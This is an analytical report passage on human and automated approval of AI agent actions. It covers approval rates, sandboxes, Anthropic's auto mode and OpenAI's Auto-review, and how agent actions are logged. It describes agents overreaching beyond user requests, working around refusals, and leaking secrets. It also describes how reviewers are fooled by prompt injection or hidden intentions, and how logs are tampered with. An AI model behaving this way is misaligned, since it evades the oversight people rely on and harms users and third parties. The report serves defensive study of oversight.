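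The two effects need different remedies. A more striking dialog may counter habituation, but users will soon get used to that too if it appears for every command. Users also correctly believe that the next request is almost certainly harmless, and only changing which requests reach them can alter that belief.

### Why unsafe approval rates differ between studies

The testers approved about 86% of dangerous commands, while participants in the four-interface experiment approved between 24% and 55% of harmful requests. In one part of *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases, and had to approve or refuse each of its 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for.

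| Study | Share of requests that were harmful or unwanted | Unsafe approval rate | Legitimate approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | One per session | 86.4% | Not reported |
| Yan, approval of every action | 39% | 40.3% | 94.1% |
| Four-interface experiment | 50% | 24.2% to 55.0% | 85.8% to 91.7% |

Yan's unsafe approval rate depends on which actions count as unwanted. Of the 34 participants, 30 let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but few people would mind. Excluding that call lowers the rate from 40.3% to 32.4%. Only seven participants let the agent post publicly that the user was travelling.

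Rarity could in principle explain most of the difference between the testers and the other two groups. A rough estimate uses odds, the chance of missing a target divided by the chance of catching it. In the luggage experiment, the odds of a miss rose from 0.07/0.93 to 0.30/0.70 as tools became rare, an increase by a factor of about 5.7. With the conventional prompt in the four-interface experiment, participants approved 55% of harmful requests, which gives odds of 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22. Multiplying by the same factor gives

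1.22 × 5.7 ≈ 7.0, or an unsafe approval rate of 7.0/8.0 ≈ 87%.

This is very close to the testers' 86%, but partly by luck. Finding a wrench in a picture is a different task from judging a command, and the harmful requests were not equally hard to recognise. In the four-interface experiment, the evidence for many violations was in earlier steps that the conventional prompt didn't show. The testers' command was visibly dangerous, so they should have done better than participants with that prompt even if harmful requests were equally rare for both groups.

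So something other than rarity must have made the testers worse. One likely cause is that reviewing was not their main task. Participants in the four-interface experiment had practised and spent about 20 minutes only reviewing, whereas the testers were working on code and the prompts interrupted them. The testers also had little to lose in a test environment, and some had already answered 50 or more prompts, compared with at most 12 decisions in the other experiment (not counting practice).

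The comparison can't show how much each cause contributed, because the studies differ in all of these respects. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* expects habituation to become the main risk when violations are rare, and recommends that future studies vary how often they occur. Such a study would keep the screen, the instructions and the harmful requests the same, and change only the number of harmless requests between them. The 24% achieved with the best of the four screens measures what alert people can do, and is probably too optimistic for someone who answers prompts all afternoon while trying to finish something else.

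## Which actions should a person decide?

Reviewers miss a larger share of harmful requests when such requests are rare, and probably also when they have many requests to answer. Software should therefore ask for approval only when the reviewer's answer is likely to be worth the time and attention it takes, which depends on the reviewer as well as the action.

### A rule for when to ask

Suppose an agent is about to take an action. Let *p* be the chance that the action is harmful and *H* the size of the harm in money. If the software lets the action run, the expected loss is *p* × *H*. If it asks a person first, that person spends time worth *c*. They catch a harmful action with probability *d*. They refuse a harmless one with probability *r*, which loses the value *B* that the action would have had. Asking pays when

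*p* × *d* × *H* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *r* × *B*.

The left side is the average harm that a review prevents, and the right side is the loss it causes. The variable *d* is one minus the unsafe approval rate, and *r* is one minus the legitimate approval rate.

Take *p* = 1 in 1,000, *H* = $3,000, *c* = $0.60 and *B* = $5. At $65 an hour, $0.60 pays for about 33 seconds of a person's time.

| Reviewer | *d* | *r* | Harm prevented per request | Cost per request | Does asking pay? | Asking pays once *H* exceeds |
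|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | 0.136 | 0.03 | $0.41 | $0.75 | No | about $5,500 |
| Participants with a conventional prompt | 0.45 | 0.083 | $1.35 | $1.01 | Yes | about $2,300 |
| Participants with the ledger | 0.758 | 0.142 | $2.27 | $1.31 | Yes | about $1,700 |

This is only an illustration. The sums of money are hypothetical, and the rates come from different studies. In the first row, *d* comes from the testers, but *r* is the share of all permission prompts that Anthropic says Claude Code users reject. The rates in the other two rows come from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, where half of the requests were harmful. If only one request in a thousand were harmful, reviewers would probably catch a smaller share of them, so those rows are optimistic.

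The result in the first row also depends on how long people take to answer. If the testers answered each prompt in less than about 14 seconds, asking them would be worthwhile after all, because so quick a check is justified even if it rarely catches anything. But *c* should also include the interruption to the person's work and their reduced attention to the next request, both of which are hard to estimate.

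The consultancy McKinsey reportedly found that human oversight made up 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of a bank's customer-service agent. Tokens, the word fragments that model providers charge for, made up 20 to 25%. These figures are second-hand and cover a single agent. They come from *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an opinion piece in The Business Times by an executive at the database company MongoDB. The piece does not name the McKinsey publication or explain what counted as oversight. The figures also leave out the harm that the reviews prevented, so they don't show whether the reviews were worth their cost.

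### Harm that nobody can undo

The average loss is a useful guide when a person or company can absorb such losses many times over. Suppose 99 in 100 harmful actions cost $1,000 each to repair and the hundredth costs $201,000, for an average of $3,000. A large company that runs millions of actions will lose about $3,000 per harmful action. A freelancer may never have a $201,000 loss, but could also have one in the first week and go out of business.

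The estimate of *p* is also least reliable for disasters, such as an agent deleting a production database, because few organisations have much data on them. And the harm may fall on someone other than the person who saves time by not asking, for example if the agent damages a colleague's branches. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, suggest exploring mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems.

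A check can be worth requiring even if it prevents only a small share of the harm. If *H* is $1 million, asking the testers is clearly worthwhile, because it costs 75 cents per request and prevents $136 of expected harm, but another $864 remains. The rule only compares asking with letting the action run, and for irreversible actions there are often better options than either. A company can withhold the access rights, or have the software copy the branches before it deletes them. A copy lowers *H* even when the reviewer isn't paying attention.

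### Sandboxes and trial runs

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files and networks an agent can reach. Most harm inside it is small or easy to repair, so asking a person for approval there is seldom worthwhile. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. According to Anthropic, the drawback is maintenance, because someone must configure each new capability and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation.

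A sandbox can also show what a command does before anyone has to approve it. The command "make clean && make" usually deletes temporary files and rebuilds a program, but what it deletes depends on a file in the project. A reviewer who sees only the command can't tell whether it will delete a folder of build products or the source code and its entire history.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Caper for such cases. Caper saves a snapshot of the agent's isolated workspace, cuts off the network and runs the command. It then gives a language model a short report of the files changed, the secrets read and the connections attempted. The model compares these effects with the user's request and decides whether to approve them. If it approves, the changes stay. Otherwise, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

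Of 682 coding tasks with a hidden danger, 19.7% ended in harm when the agent ran without approval, compared with 6.7% when it ran with Caper. The researchers also built pairs of tasks with identical requests and commands, where a tool destroyed files in one task and was harmless in the other. Caper blocked 1.0% of the harmless tasks. The same model without the report of effects blocked 61.8% of them, because the requests and commands alone didn't show which tools were dangerous.

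Restoring a snapshot cannot recall an email or bring back a branch deleted from a shared server. Caper disconnects the network for this reason, so a trial run of the branch deletion would show little more than an attempt to contact the server. Wu and colleagues did not test attackers who write tools that run harmlessly in a sandbox and do harm later.

### Tiers of risk and standing permission

Actions that leave the sandbox differ greatly in how much damage they can do. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends letting agents read data on their own and having one person approve low-risk changes. Payments, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval, which may mean several reviewers or confirmation through a separate channel. If nobody answers in time, the software should normally block the action.

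AWS also advises against letting a language model choose the tier by itself if it reads the same untrusted material as the request, because planted text could cause it to misclassify the action as low-risk. Fixed rules should determine the final tier.

In the invoice case, these tiers would correctly stop the agent when it tried to email report.csv, but the reviewer would still need the file's history to judge well whether to allow the email.

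A person can give standing approval to a pattern of routine actions, so that later actions matching it run without being reviewed again. Approving every future use of a tool, however, removes oversight of that tool. AWS recommends limiting each standing approval to a specific command, form of argument or resource, making it revocable, and excluding riskier actions.

Software could also grant standing permission on the strength of past approvals. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) requires *N* approvals in a row, and one rejection resets the count. If each request gets approved with probability *q*, the expected number of reviews is

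(1 − *q*ᴺ) / ((1 − *q*) × *q*ᴺ).

With *q* = 0.9, getting 29 approvals in a row takes about 202 reviews on average. The paper gives the same figure for changes to documentation, and 965 for changes to business logic. It concedes that for rarer actions, the calculation mainly shows which ones nobody can responsibly automate. A long run of approvals is weak evidence if the reviewer approved actions without reading them.

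### Plans and checkpoints inside a task

Approving a plan lets one review cover many actions, but the plan leaves out details such as which branches the agent will treat as old. Checkpoints during the work can show reviewers these details if they are well timed.

Zhou and colleagues first watched eight people use agents that ran a whole task before the user checked anything. When the result was wrong, most noticed that something was off, went through the steps from the beginning to find the first mistake, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid the rest.

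The researchers built a model that places checkpoints to minimise the total time this routine takes. It extends earlier work by Eric Horvitz, whose models, like the rule above, weigh a single decision. In a long task, one early mistake can spoil everything after it. If the user has verified step *i* and the next check comes after step *j*, the expected time is

time to check + Σ P(first mistake at step *m*) × (time to find it + time to correct it + time to redo steps *m* to *j*) + expected time for the rest of the task,

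where the sum covers the steps from *i* + 1 to *j*. The software works backwards from the end of the task and chooses the checkpoints with the lowest total. In one five-step example, the agent gets the first two steps right 70% of the time each and the later ones 85% or 90%. A user who has verified step 1 should then check after steps 2 and 3, and not again until step 5.

Forty-eight people tested these checkpoints in simulated shopping, image editing and a cooking game. The checkpoints cut the average time per task by 13.5%, from 264.7 seconds with a single check at the end to 228.9 seconds, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. They saved about 29% of the time when the mistake came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Early checks saved the most time, which is also a reason to review the plan.

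All the tasks in the comparison contained a planted mistake. When the agent makes no mistakes, checkpoints can only add time, so their benefit will shrink as agents improve. The model is also based only on time, so an email to the wrong person counts as no worse than a wrong item in a shopping cart. This makes it useful for scheduling checks on ordinary work but poorly suited to deciding whether someone should approve a payment.

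### Rules that users write in advance

Users can also make some decisions before the agent starts. Yan tested this with the same simulated day, comparing the 34 people who decided on every action with two other groups, 113 people in all.

In one of these groups, a model let eight of the 18 actions run and passed the other ten to the participant, including all seven overreaching ones. Participants in the other group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

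| Method | Overreaching actions blocked | Approval requests per person | Total time per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142.1 s |
| Review by a model first | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120.0 s |
| Rules written in advance | 39.6% | 10.9 | 128.8 s |

After adjustment, people who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked less than the group with model review, but that difference was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Writing the rules took time, so the time they saved compared with approving every action was too small to distinguish from chance.

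Participants in this group approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, and "allow" rules let through only 15. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day.

When asked to approve an overreaching action, people who had written rules did so 66.8% of the time, compared with 40.3% for people who were asked about every action. The first figure leaves out requests that a "never" rule had already blocked, so it may overrepresent lenient participants. But that can't fully explain the gap, because 60.4% of all overreaching actions in the rules group went ahead. Writing rules may have made people feel they had already made the important decisions, although Yan's study can't test that.

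The clearest missed opportunity for a firm rule was access to private information. Every such action in the simulated day was overreach, so "never" would have blocked them all without blocking anything participants needed. Only 10 of 35 participants chose it, and 23 chose "ask". Participants couldn't have known this in advance, and in other categories "never" also blocked actions they needed. The study's categories were coarse, and narrower rules might be easier to commit to. Yan suggests, for example, allowing messages to one familiar recipient while still asking about new ones. The consequences were also imaginary, so people might set firmer rules for their own bank account.

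### Anthropic's automated reviewer

Claude Code sessions in the terminal now start in auto mode, Anthropic's name for its automated reviewer, on every plan, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

Many actions run without review by the model. These include calls to tools that cannot change anything, such as those that read or search files, and commands that match a narrow rule written by the user. Auto mode ignores rules broad enough to allow arbitrary code, such as one that allows every Python command. Edits inside the project folder also run without review, because users can inspect them through version control.

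Most other actions, including commands and web requests, go to the model. In the first stage, it outputs only yes to block or no to allow, under an instruction to block when in doubt. Most actions pass. In the second stage, the model reviews each flagged action using the same material, but reasons in writing before deciding. Because this stage can only clear flagged actions, it inevitably lets through some overreach that the first stage caught.

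The model has more than 20 default rules about what to block, such as mass deletion, switching off logs and sending internal data outside. It checks for exceptions and then for the user's authorisation. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user said "cancel my job" and the agent chose the job with the most similar name on a shared computer cluster. Auto mode should block that cancellation, because the job might belong to someone else.

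If the model blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach rather than work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software refers the decision to the user.

The reviewing model sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's words or tool results. Anthropic removes the agent's words because they might lead the reviewer to a bad decision, for instance through a claim that the user had already agreed. It removes tool results because planted instructions usually arrive through them. If a file contains instructions to send the project's passwords to a website and the agent tries to follow them, the reviewer doesn't see the file, but it can see that the user didn't ask for this.

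Under this restriction, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found a job's name in a list or made it up. Tracking where data came from would supply that information. Anthropic also tried showing the reviewer only the actions. That version caught the most overreach, but it also blocked things users had clearly asked for.

### How often auto mode is wrong

In Anthropic's tests, the system wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 overreaching ones. Because the second sample is so small, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The system did better on the dangerous commands shown to the testers, blocking 89%, perhaps because those commands were so plainly dangerous.

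The reviewer typically errs by assuming the user has consented to more than they have. If a user says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, a set of proposed changes to code), the reviewer may take this as permission for the agent to overwrite the shared history. It may also treat approval of one action as approval of the next. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the instructions, but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its side effects.

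Auto mode did less well in an independent test by Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), *Measuring the Permission Gate*, which used 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target, reach or risk was not. The miss rate was 81%, according to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, partly because many risky changes were file edits, which skip the classifier. The requests were ambiguous by design, and Anthropic has strengthened the system since, so 81% isn't an estimate for everyday use. But the test shows that which actions skip the classifier can matter as much as how well it judges the others.

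Wu and colleagues found that 14.8% of their 682 tasks ended in harm under auto mode. For the tools with hidden destructive code, the rate was 62.7%, compared with 7.8% for Caper. They ran auto mode with an OpenAI model instead of Anthropic's own, so the figures are better evidence about auto mode's design than about the product customers use.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI released Auto-review for its coding agent, Codex, in April 2026. Actions inside the sandbox run without review, and a separate agent judges requests to go outside it based on the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely impact.

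In the snapshot of 10,000 actions, 720 needed review. Auto-review approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. If each review by a person cost 60 cents, having people review all 720 requests would have cost $432, while having them review only the three that reached the user would have cost $1.80.

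| | Anthropic's auto mode | OpenAI's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What skips review | Read-only tools, narrow user rules, edits in the project folder | Everything inside the sandbox |
| Ordinary actions blocked | 0.4% of 10,000 | 0.9% of those leaving the sandbox |
| Overreach missed | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of synthetic cases |

The rates don't show which reviewer is better. OpenAI's synthetic cases may be easier than real ones, and counting the actions that stayed inside the sandbox lowers its figure for ordinary actions to 0.07%.

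Anthropic commissioned a comparison from Trajectory Labs, which hid malicious instructions in the material that agents read. The attacks succeeded in 5.83% of attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review and in none against three Claude models with auto mode. Without any reviewer, the rates were 19.03% for Sol and an average of 0.09% for Anthropic's latest models. Auto-review stopped most of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against Sol, while the Claude models resisted nearly all attacks even without a reviewer. The test covered only planted instructions, not agents that overstep while trying to help.

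### Does this only move trust to another model?

Users who rely on an automated reviewer are trusting a second model because they don't fully trust the first. Both models may miss the same problems, and the company that sells the agent usually supplies both. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that testers misled Auto-review into approving commands. They add that a model hiding its intentions could make a request that looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check actions.

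Their reply is that the two roles are separate. An agent trained to finish tasks is under pressure to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle, while the reviewer only decides whether an action should run. A separate reviewer is also easier to test and improve. These are good reasons not to let agents approve their own actions, but a separate reviewer can still share the agent's blind spots. Fixed limits help more with those. For example, Anthropic designed auto mode never to approve sending code or secrets outside, so users who want to do that must switch modes or run the command themselves.

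Whether the trade is worthwhile also depends on who would otherwise review the actions. Anthropic's Cat Wu, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, said that for the main categories of risk, auto mode's risks are "far lower than the average human reviewer". The testers' results support her claim, but the average reviewer is a low standard to compare against. Anthropic calls auto mode "arguably" a regression for people who carefully check every action, and still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

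Having both auto mode and a person review every action adds less protection than it seems to. Auto mode missed 116 of the commands shown to the testers, who had refused only six of them, or about 5%. With the illustrative costs used earlier, asking such reviewers about every action that auto mode allows would be worth the cost only if the harm exceeded about $130,000. If the reviewers caught 75.8% of what auto mode missed, the threshold would be about $16,000.

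Passing only the doubtful cases to a person doesn't guarantee a good answer either. The model in Yan's study referred all seven overreaching actions to participants, who approved 46.1% of those requests. Participants saw a description of each action and were asked for a yes or no. Auto mode's typical mistake suggests that it would be more useful to ask users what they agreed to, for example "Did you mean the shared branches too?", because they know this better than any model does.

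## What should the log of an agent's actions contain?

Asking users what they agreed to helps only while they remember. If the vendor in the invoice case asks a month later why an outside auditor has its raw invoice rows, the company needs a record of what the user wanted, what the agent did and who approved it.

### Four purposes of a log

People consult an agent's log for different reasons, and a log that serves one of them well can be useless for another.

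A developer debugging an agent needs to know the model's input and output. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the example of a coding agent that fails to fix a bug because it doesn't see all the error messages in the terminal. From the agent's output alone, this looks like poor reasoning, so the log has to include both what the terminal printed and what reached the model. It can usually leave out the user's name.

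Someone looking for misuse needs that name, or at least an account number, but often doesn't need the content. If an agent that normally opens ten customer records a day opens 4,000 in an hour, the account, the tool and the times are enough to raise an alarm. Some detection doesn't need a stored log at all. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) compares live monitoring to a filter that deletes harmful text messages without keeping a chat history. Such a monitor finds only what it can recognise at the time, whereas people can search a log later for behaviour nobody had thought to look for.

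To reconstruct an incident, an investigator needs the order of events, everything the agent read, and the exact versions of the model and the software around it. To establish who authorised an action, the investigator also needs the user's request, the permission in force and the reviewer's answer, which a developer may never need for debugging.

### One email at three levels of detail

Chan and colleagues treat a log's level of detail as a key design decision, with options ranging from summaries or samples of an agent's behaviour to a record of everything it does. Three levels cover most practical choices. Level 1 contains only metadata: the time, tool, identities involved and outcome. Level 2 adds the exact arguments of each action and any approvals. Level 3 adds the full content, including prompts, retrieved pages, tool results and stated reasoning.

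The table shows the email from the invoice case at each level, with invented details. The fingerprint is a short code that software computes from a file's contents, so a changed file gets a different code.

| Level | What the log holds about the email |
|---|---|
| 1. Metadata | 3 March, 14:32:07. Agent "accounts-assistant" for user 218, session 4471. Tool: send email. Outcome: success. |
| 2. Actions and approvals | Also the auditor's address, the subject and text of the email, and the attachment (report.csv, fingerprint 9f3c). Approval: user 218 pressed yes at 14:31:58. |
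| 3. Full content | Also the user's instruction ("summary totals only"), the vendor's note with its planted instructions, the invoice rows, the contents of report.csv and the model's stated reasoning. |

The company can learn from the level 1 record that the agent sent an email, when, and on whose behalf, but not whether the email went to the auditor or to a stranger.

The level 2 record identifies the recipient, the file and the approver. If earlier actions were logged at the same level, an investigator may also find the command that copied invoice rows into report.csv. But if the agent used a script to copy them, the arguments may contain only the script's name. The record also can't show that sending the rows was wrong, because the restriction was in the user's instruction.

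At level 3 the investigator can see the restriction, the rows and the planted note, but these don't prove that the note caused the copying. One way to test this is to rerun the agent with and without the note, several times each because a model's output can vary from run to run. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep the model version, settings and complete inputs partly so that investigators can attempt such reconstructions.

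The boundary between the second and third levels is less clear than it looks in the table. The text of an email is an argument of the send action, so a level 2 log of an email agent contains a lot of private correspondence. But a web search may have three words of arguments and hundreds of pages of results.

A level 2 log would be much more useful if it also kept the user's explicit restrictions, which rarely take more than a few lines. Without them, the consent ledger's monitor missed most cumulative violations.

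### Which component to log, and who keeps the log

Chan and colleagues propose activity logs alongside live monitoring and agent identifiers. An identifier marks an agent's output or request to show the other party that an agent is involved, and possibly which one. It could come with an "agent card" listing, for example, the agent's user, developer, tools and permissions. A regulator who receives complaints about a financial scam could then trace the transactions to an agent and ask the company running it to investigate.

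Chan and colleagues discuss logs kept by deployers and by tool providers. The deployer, the company that runs the agent for its users, can see everything that goes into and comes out of the agent. The provider of a tool, such as an email service, sees only the requests it receives. Chan and colleagues suggest that deployers' logs are better for understanding how a tool affected the agent, and providers' logs for understanding the effects of the tool itself. In the invoice case, the deployer would have the vendor's note and the email provider would have the message as it arrived.

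Agents can start other agents, and a user can give an unfinished task to a new agent, so investigators may have to combine several logs. People can also run an agent on their own hardware with a downloaded model, so there is no deployer to keep a log. Chan and colleagues present these measures as options that need more research, and they do not call for immediate adoption.

Ezell and colleagues consider what evidence would reveal each possible cause of an incident. The cause may be how developers trained and built the system, the circumstances of its use (an ambiguous task, a faulty tool, a malicious web page), or an error by the agent, such as overlooking or misinterpreting information. They recommend separate records for each component.

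| Component | What to record |
|---|---|
| Model | Version and settings, everything it took in, stated reasoning, outputs and proposed actions |
| Surrounding software | The user's original prompt, the developer's standing instructions, tool results as they arrived, calls sent to tools, verdicts of any filters, changes between versions |
| Tools | Name and version, actions attempted, information returned, errors, how the agent got access, the tool's state before, during and after |

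The log should include the state of the tools the agent uses, which is easy to leave out because the agent's own messages seem to cover it. In the failed pizza order from the Microsoft studies, a record of the cart would have exposed the mistake.

Ezell and colleagues want incident reports to name the model version and the tools, and to include a redacted log. Developers and deployers would keep the complete records and give them to investigators on request. Public databases of AI incidents depend on news articles and voluntary submissions, so they seldom contain logs.

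Ezell and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal private information without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed it after researchers reported it. Public accounts don't show whether the model mistook the hidden text for a request from the user, or recognised it as malicious and complied anyway. These failures may need different fixes. To investigate, Ezell and colleagues would want to see the email, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning and a history of changes to Copilot's defences. The reasoning might not settle the question, since it can differ from how the model actually reached its decision.

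Their table of useful information includes access requirements, such as passwords and keys, but not a person's approval of a particular action.

### What debugging traces leave out

Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, found a similar gap in public descriptions of agents. They checked whether each of 63 documents clearly described certain functions. Forty-six of the documents were research papers, and the rest were mostly technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks.

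| Function | Clear | Partial |
|---|---|---|
| Traces or monitoring of what the agent did | 37 | 23 |
| A pause or check before a consequential action | 6 | 40 |
| A way to undo or repair an effect | 2 | 38 |
| A way for a person to challenge an action | 1 | 28 |

The criteria were strict. A document that mentioned "a human in the loop" without specifying when the person steps in and for which actions received only a "partial" rating. Retrying a failed task didn't count as repair.

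The counts cover only what the documents describe, and the systems may have controls that nobody wrote about. A paper on how well an agent writes code, for example, has little reason to describe a complaints procedure. Shi and DiFranzo chose the documents for their detail, not at random. One person did the main coding of the documents, and no second coder checked it. The difference between 37 and 2 is probably too large to be explained by coding errors, but it reflects what writers chose to describe more than how companies operate.

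Shi and DiFranzo discuss what a log of a sent message can leave out. The tool history may record that the agent sent the message, but not which request authorised the recipient, which policy allowed it, whether it contained private data, or who can retract it. A vendor whose invoices leaked needs most of this information, even though someone debugging the email tool doesn't need any.

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and found that logs commonly keep inputs and results, but less consistently keep reasoning and permissions. The paper's explanation is that software can copy inputs and results as they pass through, but someone has to deliberately attach a permission to an action. Some tools fill gaps afterwards. Watson, for example, reconstructs possible reasoning from the agent's inputs and outputs. A log should clearly label such a reconstruction,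 or a later reader may mistake it for something the agent wrote.

Shi and DiFranzo recommend giving each action an identifier and producing different views of the same record for different readers. A developer would see the full sequence. An outsider affected by an action, such as the vendor, might see only that action, the authority claimed for it, the organisation responsible and how to request a correction.

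### A record of approval

If a log contains only the word "approved", a later reader can't tell what the reviewer agreed to. The four-interface experiment suggests that a reviewer's answer can depend on what the screen shows, so the log has to record both the answer and the screen.

| Part | Fields | The invoice email |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer saw | The exact text and evidence on the screen, the time it appeared, the fingerprint of any file involved | "Send report.csv to the auditor?", with no file history; 14:31:55; 9f3c |
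| What they answered | Who or what answered, the answer, how far it extends, the time | User 218; yes; this email only; 14:31:58 |
| What then ran | The tool, its exact arguments, file fingerprints, the result | Send email to the auditor with report.csv; 9f3c; success |

The matching fingerprints show that the agent didn't rewrite the file between approval and sending. The times show that the user answered within three seconds, which is too little time to open and check the attachment but might be reasonable for a familiar request. The text of the prompt may matter most in a dispute. It contained nothing about raw rows, so the user lacked what they needed to judge the request, and the company would have difficulty blaming them.

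The log needs a field for "who or what answered" because software now gives many approvals. A command may run because someone pressed yes, because it matched a rule the user wrote months ago, or because an automated reviewer allowed it. For a rule, the log should include the text, author and date. For an automated reviewer, it should include the model version, the material the reviewer saw and any reason it gave.

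The log should also include refusals. If an agent gets around a refusal by another route, a log of only approved actions would make the workaround look like ordinary work. A company also needs the refusals to calculate what share of unsafe actions and what share of legitimate actions its reviewers approve.

### What OpenTelemetry records by default

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardises how software records its activity, so that one company's monitoring tools can read another's records. Its basic unit is the span, a timed record of one operation. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines the fields for spans that record creating and running an agent.

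| Status | Fields for running an agent |
|---|---|
| Required | Type of operation, provider of the model |
| Required when available or applicable | Agent's name, identifier and version; conversation identifier; data source; model requested; type of any error |
| Recommended | Model that responded, word fragments read and written, reason the model stopped, settings such as temperature |
| Opt-in | Messages to the model, messages from the model, standing instructions, definitions of the tools |

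By default, the record of an agent's run is close to level 1. Turning on the opt-in messages moves it to level 3, because they can include tool calls with their arguments and results. OpenTelemetry warns that these messages are likely to contain sensitive information, and lets software makers offer ways to filter or shorten them.

Greptime (2026), a database company, shows that a programmer can start recording calls to OpenAI's models with one line of Python, but has to turn on the capture of prompts and answers separately. TrueFoundry, an AI infrastructure company, also describes the event that carries a model call's full content as opt-in. This default protects privacy, but a company that never changed it may discover after an incident that it has the times and costs of every model call and none of the text.

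Neither table of agent fields includes who approved an action, what the reviewer saw or which permission applied. Developers can add their own fields, but other companies' tools won't be able to interpret them. OpenTelemetry still labels the conventions as in development and has moved them to a separate repository (OpenTelemetry, *Moved*), so the fields may change. The conventions only define a format, so an administrator can export approvals from an agent product only if its maker records them and makes them available.

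### Detecting changes to the log

A log is weak evidence if the agent, or someone manipulating it, can rewrite it. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) tested four open-source agents that run on a user's own computer. They report that most such agents keep a simple log file that malicious add-ons or tools can overwrite. An attacker who could only send messages to the agent tampered with the logs of three of the four, including IronClaw, a version built for security. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts. They recommend that only the software running the agent be able to write to the log, and that the storage either allow only additions or make changes detectable.

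A hash chain makes changes detectable. A hash function turns any text into a fingerprint of fixed length, and in practice nobody can find a second text with the same fingerprint. In a chain, each fingerprint covers both the new entry and the previous fingerprint. For three entries *e*₁, *e*₂ and *e*₃ and a hash function *H*,

*h*₁ = *H*(*e*₁), *h*₂ = *H*(*h*₁, *e*₂), *h*₃ = *H*(*h*₂, *e*₃).

Suppose a user refuses to let the agent send the file, the agent sends it anyway, and someone later changes the refusal in the log to an approval. The fingerprints in this example are invented and much shorter than real ones.

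| Entry | Original text | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent asks to send report.csv to the auditor | a41c | a41c |
| 2 | User 218 answers no | 7be0 | d952 |
| 3 | Agent sends report.csv to the auditor | 93d5 | 0c6f |

Anyone who recomputes the chain gets d952 for the second entry, where the log has 7be0, and can tell that something has changed. But a forger who can rewrite the whole file can also replace the later fingerprints to make the log consistent. To detect this, someone has to keep a copy of the latest fingerprint, 93d5, where the forger can't change it. The forged chain ends in 0c6f, which doesn't match the copy. The copy also reveals whether a forger has deleted the third entry, because the shortened chain ends in 7be0. It doesn't protect entries written after it was made.

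The chain can show that someone altered a record, but not that the record was complete or true when the software wrote it. If the software logged "yes" when the user had pressed no, the chain would preserve the error. If the agent sent the file through a script that the recorder didn't cover, the log would have no third entry, and every fingerprint would still match.

Finding such gaps requires a second record from a source the agent doesn't control. The email provider's log would contain the message to the auditor even if the agent's log did not. For actions on the user's own computer, the operating system can keep this record. Pirch and colleagues used its monitoring functions to observe what the agents did to files and networks, partly because an agent might undo an effect before anyone checked. But an outside record usually contains less information about the task. It can show that a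 file left the computer, but someone has to match that event to the agent's log to find out which request led to it. Wang and colleagues found that few logging systems combine the two kinds of record.

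## What does detailed logging cost in privacy, and what reduces the cost?

Matching an agent's log against records from the operating system and the email provider makes gaps easier to find. It also leaves several organisations with copies of the same private material, much of it about people who have never used the agent.

### Whose data an agent's log holds

A chatbot's log mostly contains what the user typed and what the chatbot replied, but an agent's log can also contain whatever the agent opened. If an agent searches an inbox for one invoice, a full-content log may hold every message the search returned, including a colleague's sick note and a job applicant's salary history. The user accepted the agent's terms of use, but the colleague and the applicant didn't, and they probably don't know the log exists.

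The log also reveals information about the user. Chan and colleagues point out that if agents take over a wide range of people's activities, information about the agents may amount to information about their users. Agents may even be easier to watch than people, because their activity passes through one company, the deployer.

Logs also capture passwords and keys. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes a coding agent that was told to get one access token from a configuration file. The file also contained production passwords and a token for the human resources system. In each of ten sessions over three weeks, the agent read the whole file and sent its contents to an outside AI service. When it later found a copy of the project without that file, it retrieved all the computer's environment variables (settings that programs share, which often include passwords). The account comes from NordLayer,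 a security vendor whose monitoring product observed the sessions. A full log of those sessions would give anyone who read it working passwords.

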